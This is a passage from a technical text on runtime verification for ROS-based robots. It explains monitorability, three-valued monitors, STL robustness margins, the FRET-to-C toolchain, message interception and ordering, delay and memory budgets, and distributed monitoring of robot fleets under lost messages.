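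The property in the last row looks sensible, but a monitor can never reach a verdict on it because any finite trace can continue in a way that makes it true or false. If the trace continues with endless requests and no results, the property is false. If it continues with endless results and no further requests, every request has received its result and the property is true. Even when a driving goal has gone unanswered for a week, the correct output is still "not yet decided".

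The difficulty disappears if the trace is complete. Once the robot has powered down at the end of a shift, a program can search the log for requests without results and give a definite answer. Amjad and colleagues distinguish a run that has ended from a finite observation of a run that continues. An engineer who checks logs after the shift can therefore use requirements that would be useless in a live monitor.

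### Monitorability

Researchers call a property monitorable if every finite trace has some continuation that leads to a definite verdict. They call a finite trace "ugly" if it has no such continuation. The property "every driving goal eventually gets a result" is not monitorable, because every finite trace is ugly for it.

Requirement A is a safety property, which means that every violation of it shows up in a finite trace. Co-safety properties, such as "eventually p", are those whose every satisfaction shows up in a finite trace. Bollig explains in *Runtime Verification* (2026) that all safety and co-safety properties are monitorable, as are some properties that are neither, such as "eventually p, or always q".

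Amjad and colleagues arrange several definitions of monitorability in a hierarchy, with proofs that they checked in the proof assistant Isabelle. The weakest definition requires only that at least one finite trace leads to a verdict. The strongest requires that every infinite trace reach a verdict after finitely many steps, and only properties that are both safety and co-safety meet it. Requirement A does not, because a robot that always obeys it never receives the verdict "satisfied".

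The standard definition, which lies between these two, can mislead an engineer. The unmonitorable property about driving goals becomes monitorable if it is extended to "every driving goal eventually gets a result, or somebody presses the emergency stop at some point", because a press of the button would satisfy it after any trace. But the monitor still cannot report an unanswered goal. Amjad and colleagues use the same construction, in abstract form, to separate two levels of their hierarchy. For a requirement that protects people, the useful test is therefore whether every violation becomes visible after finitely many events. Only safety properties pass this test, which is narrower than monitorability.

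### How a deadline repairs the property

Adding a deadline of T seconds turns the last row of the table into a safety property:

□(request → ◇[0, T] result).

The monitor can report a violation as soon as a request is more than T seconds old and has no result, a condition that refers only to the past. Bollig proves that a timed formula is monitorable if it has the form "always ψ" and ψ refers only to the present and the past. Requirement B already has a deadline, so it does not need this repair.

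The new property is stricter than the old one, and somebody has to choose T. In Clearpath's tutorial, one drive in a simulated warehouse was still under way after 213 s. A limit of 60 s would have raised a false alarm on that drive, while a limit of ten minutes could leave a crashed planner undetected for nearly ten minutes. Several deadlines work better than one. Nav2 could have one second to accept or reject a goal, at most two seconds between feedback messages while the robot drives, and ten minutes to deliver the result. The first two deadlines reveal a crash quickly, and the third catches a robot that keeps sending feedback while it circles a pallet.

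The monitor needs its own clock for this, as it does for requirement B. In Bollig's example, a system either sends an error event within the first second or sends nothing until 100 s have passed. After one second of silence, an observer with a clock can conclude that no error has occurred. A monitor that changes state only when an event arrives has to wait another 99 s.

### A monitor with three states

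The monitor for requirement A can be a Moore machine, which has a finite number of states, a rule that gives the next state for each event, and an output for each state.

| Current state | Output | Next state after a folded reading | After an unfolded reading | After a driving request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folded | not yet decided | Folded | Unfolded | Folded |
| Unfolded | not yet decided | Folded | Unfolded | Violated |
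| Violated | violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

On the trace from the packing run, the machine reaches "violated" at 26.5 s. The formula doesn't determine the machine's state before the first joint reading. Starting in "unfolded" is cautious, because the monitor then reports a violation if the robot tries to drive before that reading arrives.

The monitor needs only two bits to store which of its three states it is in, no matter how many readings it has processed. If joint readings arrive 100 times a second, an eight-hour shift produces 2.88 million of them.

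A monitor that blocks messages must not stay in "violated" after it rejects a request. If it did so after rejecting the request at 26.5 s, it would also reject every later request, even with the arm folded. Paltrinieri and Ferrando's monitor checks only the part of the formula inside the □ before it forwards each request. A rejected request never reaches Nav2, so the violation doesn't need to carry over to the next check.

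Past-time formulas lead to equally small monitors by a different method. Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, generate a program that evaluates each part of the formula at every event, using the current predicates and the values stored from the previous step. For ¬unfold S fold, the update is

s ← fold or (s and not unfold).

If "fold" is true now, s becomes true. Otherwise s keeps its old value unless "unfold" resets it. The time per event and the memory depend on the size of the formula but not the length of the trace.

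To check the past-time version of requirement B, the monitor stores only one number, the time when a person most recently came within 2 m. If someone has stayed within that distance for at least 1.5 s since then, the monitor checks the speed.

### Monitors for any LTL formula

It is easy to write the three-state machine by hand. For formulas that combine several future operators, engineers use an automatic construction, which Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, summarise as follows:

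1. Translate both the formula and its negation into Büchi automata, which are automata that accept or reject infinite traces.
2. In each automaton, find the states from which it could still accept some infinite trace.
3. Make those the accepting states of an ordinary automaton for finite traces. It now accepts a finite trace exactly when some continuation of that trace would satisfy the formula, or the negation.
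4. Convert both automata into deterministic ones, which have a single next state for each event, and run them side by side.

When the automaton for the formula stops accepting, no continuation can satisfy the formula, and the verdict is "violated". When the automaton for the negation stops accepting, no continuation can violate the formula, and the verdict is "satisfied". While both accept, the verdict is "not yet decided".

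The resulting machine can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula, with on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ states for size n. At n = 5, that is already about four billion states. This is a worst case, and Ferrando and Cardoso point out that properties are usually small. The engineer also has to build the monitor only once. On the robot, the monitor looks up one transition per event.

Formula progression avoids building the whole machine. The monitor stores a formula and, after each step, rewrites it into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. The rule □(drive → folded) stays the same after a step that obeys it and becomes "false" after a step that breaks it. Without simplification, the formula can grow exponentially. Simplification also affects how soon the monitor reaches a verdict. For example, (○p) ∨ (○¬p) is true whatever happens next, but a simple program may not detect this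 until one more event arrives. Amjad and colleagues proved that progression gives exactly the three-valued verdicts if the simplifier recognises every formula that is always true or always false. With a weaker simplifier, the monitor can be late, but any definite verdict it gives is still correct.

### Giving up, and guessing

Engineers usually discard unmonitorable properties. Ferrando and Cardoso object that this throws away the parts that a monitor could check. In their example, a rover inspects tanks of radioactive material. As long as the rover measures low radiation, the monitor waits. If the rover measures high radiation, it must eventually move to a decontamination zone. If it measures medium radiation, it must inspect tanks again and again, forever. The monitor can confirm the move to decontamination, and it can report a violation if any other event occurs before the first medium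 or high reading. Once the rover has measured medium radiation, the monitor cannot reach a verdict.

Their program takes a finished Moore machine and searches from each undecided state for a path to "satisfied" or "violated". If no path exists, it changes that state's output to a fourth verdict, "give up". The robot can then stop the monitor and free its memory, and the operator learns that nothing is checking the property anymore.

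This lets the monitor report when it can't reach a verdict, but it doesn't expand what the monitor can check. The rover's monitor gives up in the branch where the rover is supposed to patrol, so it would never reveal that the inspections had stopped. Adding a deadline to the property, such as an inspection at least every ten minutes, would let the monitor detect this. In the simplest case, "the rover inspects tank 1 again and again", Ferrando and Cardoso's monitor can only give up, and they recommend rewriting the property.

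*Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) proves that every property has a best safety approximation, the strictest safety property that permits everything the original permits. A monitor for the approximation reports "violated" on exactly the same finite traces as a monitor for the original. A co-safety approximation preserves the "satisfied" verdicts in the same way. If an engineer writes one formula that combines requirement A with "every driving goal eventually gets a result", the formula's best safety approximation is requirement A alone. The engineer can therefore find out before deployment that the monitor will catch every drive with the arm out but will never catch an unanswered goal.

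A monitor can instead split "not yet decided" into two states, according to whether the property would hold if the trace ended now. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties* (2026) uses four states: currently satisfied, permanently satisfied, currently violated and permanently violated. It applies them to properties that compare numbers, where a solver has to work out whether any future values could change the state. A solver can do this for suitable theories, such as linear arithmetic over the integers.

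A "current" verdict can reverse at the next event, which is acceptable on an operator's screen but risky in a monitor that blocks messages. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues describe a filter for ROS services that rejects a request if the verdict is either "violated" or "so far violated". With the property "every request eventually gets an answer", such a filter would reject every request, because none has an answer when it arrives. A monitor should block messages only for properties whose violations are permanent.

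### How much margin requirement B leaves

A true-or-false verdict treats a robot that slows to 0.29 m/s the same as one that stops. STL can also measure the difference with a number called robustness, which is positive when a signal satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. The size of the number is the margin. For the predicate v ≤ 0.3, the robustness is 0.3 − v. "Eventually" takes the largest value in its interval, because the condition only has to hold once. "Always" takes the smallest, because a single violation makes the formula false. "Or" takes the larger of two values, "and" takes the smaller, and "not" reverses the sign.

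Suppose a person appears 1.8 m from the warehouse robot, and the monitor samples the speed every half second.

| Time after the person appears (s) | Speed (m/s) | 0.3 − speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.50 | −1.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | −0.80 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The largest value is 0.05, so the robot meets the deadline with 0.05 m/s to spare. If it had still been moving at 0.35 m/s at the end, the robustness would have been −0.05. After 1.0 s, the largest value so far was −0.30 and half a second was left, so the verdict was "not yet decided".

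The margin shows how far to trust the verdict. Taking a largest or smallest value never magnifies an error, so if every measurement is accurate to within 0.02 m/s, the true robustness at the sampled moments is at least 0.03 and the robot did satisfy the property there. If the wheel sensors can be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the robot may have violated the property despite the pass. A margin that shrinks from week to week can also reveal worn brakes before the first violation. Among the tools that Paltrinieri and Ferrando list, RTAMT computes this kind of margin and works with ROS.

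The full formula mixes units, so its robustness can be misleading. The implication d ≤ 2 → ψ means "d > 2, or ψ", so its robustness is the larger of d − 2 and the robustness of ψ. At 1.8 m, that is the larger of −0.2 and 0.05, which is 0.05. But if the robot's lowest speed had been 0.65 m/s, the result would be the larger of −0.2 and −0.35, which is −0.2. This number is a distance in metres. It means that the requirement would not have applied to a person standing 20 cm further away, and it doesn't show how much too fast the robot was. The engineer can divide each quantity by a typical value before comparing them, or record the speed margin separately.

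### Traces with missing or scrambled events

Robustness allows for inaccurate measurements, but messages can also vanish or arrive in the wrong order. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, define four basic kinds of damage to a trace: a step repeats, a step disappears, two neighbouring steps swap, or one step turns into another. They introduce a logic in which a researcher can state that a property is immune to a given kind of damage, and compare the many definitions of immunity and monitorability in the literature.

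Repeating a step makes no difference to Requirement A, □(drive → folded). If every step recorded both the request and the state of the arm, losing a step could hide a violation but never create a false one, because removing steps from a trace that obeys an "always" rule leaves a trace that still obeys it. But ROS delivers the request and the arm's state in separate messages, so the monitor rejects a legitimate drive if it misses the one reading that shows the arm has folded, or if it receives that reading after the driving request. Frequent readings from the arm's joints keep both errors brief.

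### From structured English to C code

A developer can make mistakes at each stage so far, when choosing the operator, setting the threshold, handling time or writing the code that updates the monitor. Engineers at NASA and their collaborators have connected three tools that automate most of this work. Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022) describe the ROS 2 version in *Monitoring ROS2*.

The first tool, FRET (Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool), accepts requirements in a restricted form of English called FRETish. A requirement must have a component, the word "shall" and a response, and it can also have a scope, a condition and a timing. Requirement A would read roughly "the robot shall always satisfy drive => folded", and requirement B "when distance <= 2 the robot shall within 1.5 seconds satisfy speed <= 0.3".

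Each FRETish requirement has a fixed meaning, which may differ from what the engineer intended. A condition takes effect when it becomes true, or at the start of the scope if it is already true. In requirement B, the 1.5 s therefore starts when the person comes within 2 m and does not restart while the person stays there. After slowing down once, the robot could accelerate to full speed beside the person without a violation, so requirement B is even more permissive than the first STL formula. FRET shows a diagram and an explanation of each requirement and includes a simulator, so an engineer can discover this before building anything.

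FRET then translates the requirement into two temporal logic formulas with time bounds, one in future-time logic and one in past-time logic. The second tool, Ogma, turns the past-time formula into a program in Copilot, a language for monitors that process streams of data. The Copilot compiler produces C code with a predictable running time. The surrounding program stores the latest sensor values in variables and calls step(). If the monitor finds a violation, it calls a handler function.

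These links between the tools came from work on aircraft. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020) describes Ogma as a prototype for adding monitors to ICAROUS, software for autonomous aircraft. Engineers had to generate and install new monitors before each flight because the requirements could change between flights. The paper suggests general monitors with adjustable parameters as a partial remedy. A warehouse could use the same idea to change the 2 m limit without recompiling.

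For ROS 2, Perez and colleagues extended Ogma to write the monitoring node as well. The engineer supplies a file listing the topic and data type of each variable. Their example is a drone in strong wind. If a motor's current and the wind speed both stay above their limits for 10 s, the current must fall back to its limit within another 10 s. The generated node subscribes to the topics for current and wind speed, runs the monitor whenever a new value arrives, and publishes an empty message if the drone breaks the rule.

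Two features of that node affect requirement B. First, it has no clock of its own, though Perez and colleagues list evaluation at fixed intervals as future work. FRET defines the 10 s condition by counting time steps. If the generated code does the same and the node takes a step for every message, ten steps would last only half a second at 20 messages a second, so the engineer has to make sure that steps and seconds agree. Second, the node publishes only violations, so a lack of output could mean that the robot is obeying every rule or that the monitor has crashed.

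The toolchain detects violations but doesn't block messages. Its advantage is that engineers can use the same requirement before and after deployment. According to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), FRET can also translate a requirement into a contract for the model checker Kind 2, although it can't automatically translate one for theorem provers such as Event-B. An engineer could prove requirement A for the task manager and monitor it for every other node from the same sentence, which removes the risk that two people formalise it differently. Checking that the C code matches that sentence requires separate testing or proof.

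## Connecting the monitor to the robot within its computing limits

A compiled monitor cannot check a robot until it receives the robot's messages. Instrumentation is the set of changes that deliver those messages to the monitor and, if necessary, let it block some of them. The monitor shares a processor, memory and battery with the software it checks. Engineers have to decide which messages it should observe, whether it should block any, where it should run and how much delay the robot can tolerate.

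### Choosing the messages

The monitor must receive at least the data used by the predicates in a property. For requirement A, these are the joint angles and the driving requests. For requirement B, they are the robot's speed and the distance to the nearest detected person, but not the camera images from which the detector calculates that distance. A colour image of 1280 by 720 pixels takes up 2.8 MB, so 30 images a second require 83 MB/s. The detector's output for one image is a few coordinates per person and fits in a few hundred bytes.

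A monitor can easily subscribe to more topics than it needs. PX4, an autopilot program for drones, makes more than 50 available to ROS. *A ROS Adapter for RTLola*, by Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, describes a tool for specifications written in RTLola, a language that computes new streams of values from incoming ones. The tool connects each input in a specification to the message field with the same name and reports an error if the robot has no such field. This check is useful because a ROS node that subscribes to a misspelled topic simply receives nothing.

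Each subscription also has delivery settings. "Best effort" delivery can lose messages, while "reliable" delivery resends lost ones. A topic may keep only the most recent messages, so a slow monitor loses the older ones. The adapter copies the publisher's settings unless the engineer changes them. For requirement A, losing one of the 100 joint readings sent each second makes the monitor's information 10 ms older, but losing one driving request can hide a violation completely.

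### Two ways to get between sender and receiver

A monitor can log a topic by subscribing to it like any other node, but to block a message, it has to receive the message before the intended receiver does. ROSRV and ROSMonitoring do this in different ways.

ROSRV relies on the Master, a central program in the first generation of ROS that works as a directory. A publisher registers its topic and address with the Master. A subscriber requests the address and then connects to the publisher directly. To add monitors without editing the nodes, ROSRV places another program, RVMaster, in front of the Master. RVMaster listens on the port that nodes use to contact the Master, and a firewall hides the real one. When a subscriber requests a publisher's address, RVMaster returns the address of a monitor, which can drop or change messages passing through it.

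RVMaster can also refuse registrations, since they all go through it. Huang and colleagues allowed only the operator's computers to publish the message that fires the LandShark's gun. RVMaster identifies computers by their IP addresses, so it doesn't stop a malicious program on a trusted computer. All the monitors run in one process, and all the robot's communication passes through them. With more than ten nodes, this delayed messages by a few milliseconds, and Huang and colleagues expected problems with many more nodes. ROS 2 has no Master for RVMaster to replace.

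ROSMonitoring reroutes only the channels that the engineer lists in a configuration file. For a channel named chatter, its generator edits the publishing node's start-up file so that the node publishes on chatter_mon instead. The monitor subscribes to chatter_mon and republishes permitted messages on chatter. It converts each message to JSON, a common text format, and sends it to a separate program called the oracle, which evaluates the property and returns a verdict. An engineer can therefore change the specification language by changing the oracle. Without the renaming step, the monitor only listens, an option that Ferrando and colleagues suggest for logging and for proprietary code.

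The engineer can rename either end of a channel, and the choice affects which messages the monitor checks. In a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover, Ferrando and colleagues wanted to discard wheel commands that were too fast for a turn. Because a person sent the commands, there was no publishing node to edit, so the researchers renamed the receiver's end. Every command on the original topic then went through the monitor, whoever had sent it.

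Paltrinieri and Ferrando's extension for actions reroutes goal requests only from the clients that the engineer lists. On the warehouse robot, an operator's tablet missing from that list could send driving goals straight to Nav2, although requirement A applies to every node. The engineer could prevent this by giving Nav2's goal service a private name and the monitor the public one. The emergency stop should not pass through a blocking monitor, because the stop would then fail whenever the monitor crashed.

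### Putting messages back in order

ROS doesn't guarantee that messages on different channels arrive in the order nodes sent them, so the monitor can still receive a driving request before the joint reading that would have made it legitimate.

ROSMonitoring 2.0 uses a buffering algorithm to restore the order:

1. Keep one queue for each channel, and add every arriving message to the end of its queue.
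2. When no queue is empty, compare the timestamps of the messages at the front and send the earliest one to the oracle.
3. Repeat step 2 until a queue is empty.

The algorithm assumes that each channel delivers its messages in order and that the timestamps come from clocks that agree. The message at the front of each queue is then older than everything behind it and everything still to arrive on that channel. The oldest of the front messages is therefore older than every other message the monitor has yet to process, so it is safe to send.

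Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues tested this message ordering on a fire-fighting drone's battery monitoring over ten runs. The monitor gave wrong verdicts only when messages were not ordered. But with ordering, messages waited a long time when one channel was quiet, because one empty queue holds up all the others.

The warehouse robot has such a channel. Its task manager requests drives at 0.4 s and 26.5 s, while joint readings arrive 100 times a second, so about 2,600 readings would queue between the two requests. The second request would wait only about 10 ms for the next joint reading, so a monitor that only listens would need more memory but would still reach its verdict promptly.

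If the monitor also blocks the joint readings, the robot can deadlock. The task manager waits for a reading that shows a folded arm before it sends a driving request, and the monitor waits for a driving request before it releases the reading. The engineer can avoid this by having the monitor block only the driving requests and just listen to the joint readings.

### Refusing an action

Blocking a driving goal is harder than blocking a topic message because the goal may already have reached Nav2. Paltrinieri and Ferrando's monitor checks the request on its way to the server and the server's response on its way back. How it reacts depends on how far the goal has progressed.

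| Where the monitor finds the violation | If it only dropped the message | What it does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a new goal | The client would wait for a reply | Replies that the goal is rejected, without contacting the server |
| Server's acceptance of the goal | The robot would drive without the client's knowledge | Cancels the goal, then tells the client that it was rejected |
| Feedback or status during the drive | The drive would continue unreported | Tries to cancel the goal and withholds the message |
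| Final result | The client would wait for the result | Tells the client that the goal was aborted |

The monitor records each accepted goal under its identifier so that it can cancel the right one. It keeps the record until the client has the result or the server confirms a cancellation.

In the simulated case study described earlier, the monitor enforced three rules across separate packages. The robot could not drive unless its arm was in a permitted pose, and during a drive it could not start a new arm movement or open its gripper. Once the drive had ended, the monitor permitted the arm movement it had rejected during the drive. Paltrinieri and Ferrando did not have to modify Nav2, MoveIt 2 or ros2_control.

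In both test scenarios, the forbidden request came when the drive was well under way. The rules as written leave a gap near the start. Suppose MoveIt 2 begins an arm movement and a driving request follows a few milliseconds later. The joints are still in the stowed pose, so the monitor permits the drive. It rejects only new arm movements, and this one has already begun. The robot therefore sets off while its arm unfolds. To close the gap, the monitor could track active arm goals in the same way as driving goals. Requirement A would then become

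□(drive → (folded ∧ ¬arm_active)).

A goal should count as active as soon as the monitor forwards the request. Otherwise, a similar gap remains until the server accepts or rejects the goal.

### What it costs to check every event

Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured the delay with a much simpler action, in which the client sends a number and the server returns that many Fibonacci numbers, sending feedback after each additional one. They varied the number of client–server pairs from 1 to 20, the goals per pair from 1 to 20, and the sequence length from 2 to 20. They ran each of the 7,600 combinations five times with the monitor and five times without it. The oracle approved every event without evaluating a property, so the added delay came only from intercepting messages, converting them and waiting for a reply.

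Runs took a median of 6.52 times as long with the monitor as without it. In the largest condition, 400 short goals took 0.877 s without the monitor and 8.766 s with it. For a single client–server pair, the added time grew in proportion to the number of goals, at about 5–8 ms per goal for the sequence lengths that Paltrinieri and Ferrando plotted. Across all conditions, the median added time per goal rose with sequence length, from 5.45 ms for two numbers to 16.80 ms for twenty.

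The relative slowdown is large because each goal takes so little time. In the largest condition, a goal took about 2.2 ms without the monitor, and the monitor added 19.7 ms. The same delay would lengthen a one-minute drive by 0.03%.

A drive produces more feedback than a Fibonacci goal, however. Based on the two medians, each additional number in the sequence, with its feedback, added roughly 0.63 ms. If Nav2 sent ten feedback messages a second, a one-minute drive would produce 600 of them, which the monitor would take about 0.4 s to process. Waiting for all of that processing would make the drive only 0.6% longer, and the robot keeps moving while feedback is processed.

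This estimate is for a desktop processor, and the robot's own computer may be slower. All events also pass through one connection to the oracle, so a driving request may have to wait behind feedback from an arm movement. Paltrinieri and Ferrando sent one goal at a time in their benchmark and did not measure this delay. They conclude that the software needs optimisation before it can handle many short or frequent actions.

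### Where the monitor runs

The connection to the oracle was already the bottleneck in the original ROSMonitoring. Ferrando and colleagues ran ten nodes that each published on one topic and subscribed to the other nine. At 100 messages a second per topic, one monitor delayed messages by less than a millisecond. At 500, it added about 270% overhead, so the system ran almost four times as slowly, and messages arrived up to 5 s late. Using ten monitors, one for each topic, reduced the overhead to 9%. At 1,000 messages a second per topic, even ten monitors couldn't keep up.

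One monitor per topic doesn't suit requirement A, because a single oracle needs both the joint angles and the driving requests. The engineer can use one monitor per property instead.

The oracle can also run on another computer, since the monitor reaches it through a network address. This saves processor time on the robot, but a blocking monitor can't approve requests if the wireless link fails. *Real-time Stream-based Monitoring* (2017) describes a compromise for groups of robots. Each robot evaluates part of the specification on its own data and sends the results to a central monitor, which uses them to evaluate the rest.

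Running a compiled monitor in the same process that handles the messages avoids most of the transport overhead. *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors* (2026) describes one written in C for MAVLink, a message protocol for drones. Using it added 13.33 microseconds in total, compared with 56.74 for an earlier version in another language. The monitor itself took about 4 microseconds, so most of the added time again came from moving data, in this case between the C code and a Python program.

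### A delay budget for the warehouse robot

Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems*, recommend deciding how much overhead is acceptable before choosing a monitoring method. Developers measure the robot's performance without a monitor and compare it with the performance they require. The difference is the most overhead that monitoring may add.

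Requirement B leaves 300 ms before the brakes must act. Suppose that tests of the warehouse robot give the following worst cases:

| Step | Time (ms) | Running total (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next camera frame, at 30 frames a second | 33 | 33 |
| Capture and deliver the image | 20 | 53 |
| Detect the person | 100 | 153 |
| Wait for the executor to run the slow-down function | 50 | 203 |
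| Decide and send the slow-down command | 10 | 213 |
| Wait for the brakes to act | 40 | 253 |

That leaves 47 ms. The 50 ms for the executor is realistic only if the slow-down function doesn't share an executor with the 250 ms route calculation.

A blocking monitor between the detector and the slow-down function would be fast enough if it added less than a millisecond, as ROSMonitoring did under light load. If it added 5 s, as in the overloaded test, the robot would travel 7.5 m before it received the warning. Blocking has no benefit for requirement B anyway, so its monitor should listen to these messages without delaying them.

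The detector's message reaches the monitor at 153 ms, and a slow-down command should follow by 213 ms. If none has arrived by then, the monitor can correct the failure by sending its own. The brakes need 40 ms to respond, which leaves 47 ms for the monitor to check its clock and for its command to reach the motors.

Watching the speed instead would take too long. The brakes begin to act at 253 ms, and at a deceleration of 1 m/s² the speed takes another 20 ms to fall by 0.02 m/s, the measurement error assumed earlier. A command sent at 273 ms takes effect at 313 ms, which is 13 ms too late. The speed is still worth monitoring for signs of brake wear.

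If 47 ms is too little, the engineer can gain time by reducing the top speed. Slowing to 0.3 m/s takes 50 ms less from 1.45 m/s than from 1.5 m/s.

Requirement A is much less demanding. A parked robot can wait 20 ms for permission to start a drive of a minute or more, so blocking is acceptable.

### Memory and power

A robot may run for weeks, so a monitor's memory must not grow with the length of the trace. *Stream-Based Monitoring with RTLola* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) lists this limit among the basic demands on a monitor for embedded systems. The hand-built monitors for requirements A and B already meet it, but an engineer with many timed formulas needs a general method for building such monitors.

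The monitor in *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026) calculates a memory limit from the time bounds in the formulas and reserves that amount once, at the start. It stores each period in which a condition holds as an interval. It uses the most memory when the condition keeps switching between true and false, because each short period needs its own interval. A bound of 1.5 s at 100 readings a second covers about 150 steps, so the monitor stores at most about 75 separate intervals. Usually the intervals merge into a few.

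Other specifications need an explicit rule for discarding old data. Baumeister and colleagues flew their adapter on a 15.5 kg drone, where the monitor compared detected people with objects in laser images. The monitor couldn't store every object, so the specification had it discard each one after 200 ms. At about 20 laser images a second, it kept the objects from roughly four images.

None of these measurements includes power use. A separate monitoring computer that draws 5 W would use 40 Wh in an eight-hour shift, or 8% of a 500 Wh battery. Caldas and colleagues cite a ROS security tool whose developers compared the robot's power draw with and without the tool running, and the same test would work for a monitor.

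Dedicated hardware can do the checking instead of the robot's processor. Engineers often use an FPGA, a chip whose circuits they can reconfigure after manufacture. Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues (2026) write in *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* that an FPGA is slower, larger and less power-efficient than a fixed circuit for the same task, takes a long time to reconfigure, and has a link to the processor with limited capacity. They propose a fixed circuit that can sit on the same chip as the processor and accepts a new formula as a short program.

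The circuit gives each temporal operator a queue of "true", "false" and "maybe" entries. For the formula "the speed is low now or within the next three steps", the circuit adds a "maybe" for each new step. If the speed is low, every "maybe" among the four newest entries becomes "true". Otherwise, the oldest of those four becomes "false" if it is still "maybe", because its time has run out. Entries leave the queue as final verdicts.

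The largest version handles 16 predicates, 16 operators and time bounds of up to 256 steps. It occupies 0.55 mm², about 0.14% of a typical processor chip, and runs at 1.25 GHz. A smaller version took 41 clock cycles to reprogram. These figures come from simulation and software that translates the design into standard logic gates. Hebballi and colleagues do not report its power consumption.

Requirement B would fit at 100 readings a second, where it has two predicates, two operators and a bound of 150 steps. At 200 readings a second the bound would be 300 steps, which is too many. But the warehouse robot doesn't need a monitor that accepts 1.25 billion observations a second, a speed useful for checking individual processor instructions. The circuit also accepts only true-or-false inputs, so other software still has to do most of the work for the two requirements, which is turning joint angles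 into "folded" and a camera image into "a person is within 2 m".

### When messages never arrive

When a fleet of robots communicates over wireless links, the monitor may never receive an important message. Suppose only one robot may be in a narrow aisle at a time, and a central monitor has to report every second whether the fleet is obeying this rule. Robot 1 reports that it has entered. The monitor receives nothing from robot 2, which may be elsewhere with nothing to report, or may be in the aisle after its message was lost. The monitor has the same evidence in both cases, so whether it answers "violation" or "no violation", it could be wrong.

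*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a violation involves events from at least two robots and messages can disappear, no monitor can always give a correct and definite answer on time, so monitors must be allowed to answer "unknown". The result doesn't apply if one robot's events are enough to decide the property, if the network guarantees a maximum delay, or if the monitor has no deadline.

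To keep "unknown" answers rare, the monitor must detect missing evidence. In Kekatos and colleagues' protocol, each robot numbers its events, so the monitor can detect that event 7 is missing if event 8 arrives without it. Each robot also sends a regular beacon with the current time and its latest event number. The beacon lets the monitor detect a lost final event, which leaves no gap in the numbers, and a missing beacon shows that a robot has gone silent. The monitor gives a definite "no violation" only for the period covered by complete evidence from every robot.

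Kekatos and colleagues tested this protocol on a surveillance swarm of four platforms, partly in simulation. In nine incidents, the swarm broke a rule that applied to the group as a whole. Monitors on the individual robots reported compliance in all nine, because no single robot had broken a rule. A central monitor wrongly reported compliance in three of the nine without the protocol and in none with it. The beacons accounted for 24 of the 364 bytes that each robot sent per reporting period. When the researchers removed them, the monitor wrongly reported compliance in 25 of 72 checks. It made no such errors with the beacons in place, but it returned "unknown" in 26 of 69 checks.

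A robot that leaves the fleet, perhaps to recharge, has to announce its departure in the same numbered stream. In six simulated missions, a monitor that treated silence as departure wrongly reported compliance 24 times. A monitor that treated silent robots as still present left undecided 27 checks that a departure message would have settled. Both problems disappeared when robots announced their departures. The protocol relies on robots to report their own events accurately, so it can't detect a faulty robot that wrongly reports that it is outside the aisle.

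Beacons could also help inside a single robot. ROSMonitoring 2.0's ordering algorithm stalls when a channel is quiet, because an empty queue might mean that a message is still on its way. If the task manager regularly sent a beacon confirming that it had sent no new requests up to a given time, the monitor could release all joint readings up to that time.

### Guidelines for ROS developers

Caldas and colleagues' advice on overhead is one of 20 guidelines for monitoring and field testing, 8 for developers and 12 for quality assurance teams. Several others concern instrumentation. Developers should give each node a single responsibility, so that it is easier to observe and isolate, and provide a logging interface, since the people who write the monitor may not have the source code. They should also make sure that timestamps never run backwards. One respondent warned that "occasionally you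 will see a large time jump" when clocks synchronise over a network. Such a jump could break the ordering algorithm, which depends on timestamps.

The researchers drew the guidelines from 27 relevant papers and from examples in 1,088 public code repositories. They then asked practitioners and researchers whether each guideline was useful, clear and applicable to systems they had worked on. They received 55 answers after sending about a thousand emails and posting on a ROS forum. Most respondents agreed with most of the guidelines. The answers didn't establish that three of the guidelines were applicable: identifying security and privacy constraints, building models for use at runtime, and generating tests and monitors automatically. Some respondents said that a model or digital twin would take more work than a small project could justify.

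This is evidence of what experienced people consider sensible. The study didn't measure whether robots that follow the guidelines fail less often, and many of the people it contacted had written the papers or code the guidelines were based on. It also lists distributed monitoring as an open challenge that none of the 20 guidelines addresses.

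## Checking a design-time model against the running robot

The monitors described so far check a requirement directly. A monitor can also check whether the robot is behaving like the model that engineers used in a proof, so that the proof covers the run in progress. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every run that the model allows meets the requirement.
2. The robot's run so far is one that the model allows.
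3. Therefore, the robot's run so far meets the requirement.

If every behavior the model allows satisfies the property (L(M) ⊆ L(φ)), and the robot's run is one of those behaviors (w ∈ L(M)), then the run satisfies the property (w ∈ L(φ)). Engineers prove the first premise before deployment, and the monitor checks the second during each run. The second premise is needed because, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains, a proof about the model implies that the real system is safe only to the extent that the model describes that system adequately.

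If the second premise is false, the proof no longer applies, but the robot may still be safe. A proof of requirement B would assume that the warehouse robot brakes at 1 m/s², but on the dusty floor described earlier it brakes at 0.8 m/s². It then violates the requirement if it is driving at 1.5 m/s when a person appears. At 1 m/s, it slows to 0.3 m/s in less than 0.9 s and easily meets the requirement, even though the braking assumption is still false.

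Monitoring an assumption can also give an earlier warning. A monitor for requirement B detects a problem only after a person approaches and the robot reacts too slowly. If the monitor checks the assumption about braking instead, weak brakes show up in any routine stop at a shelf, with nobody nearby.

### Keeping a drone inside a tube

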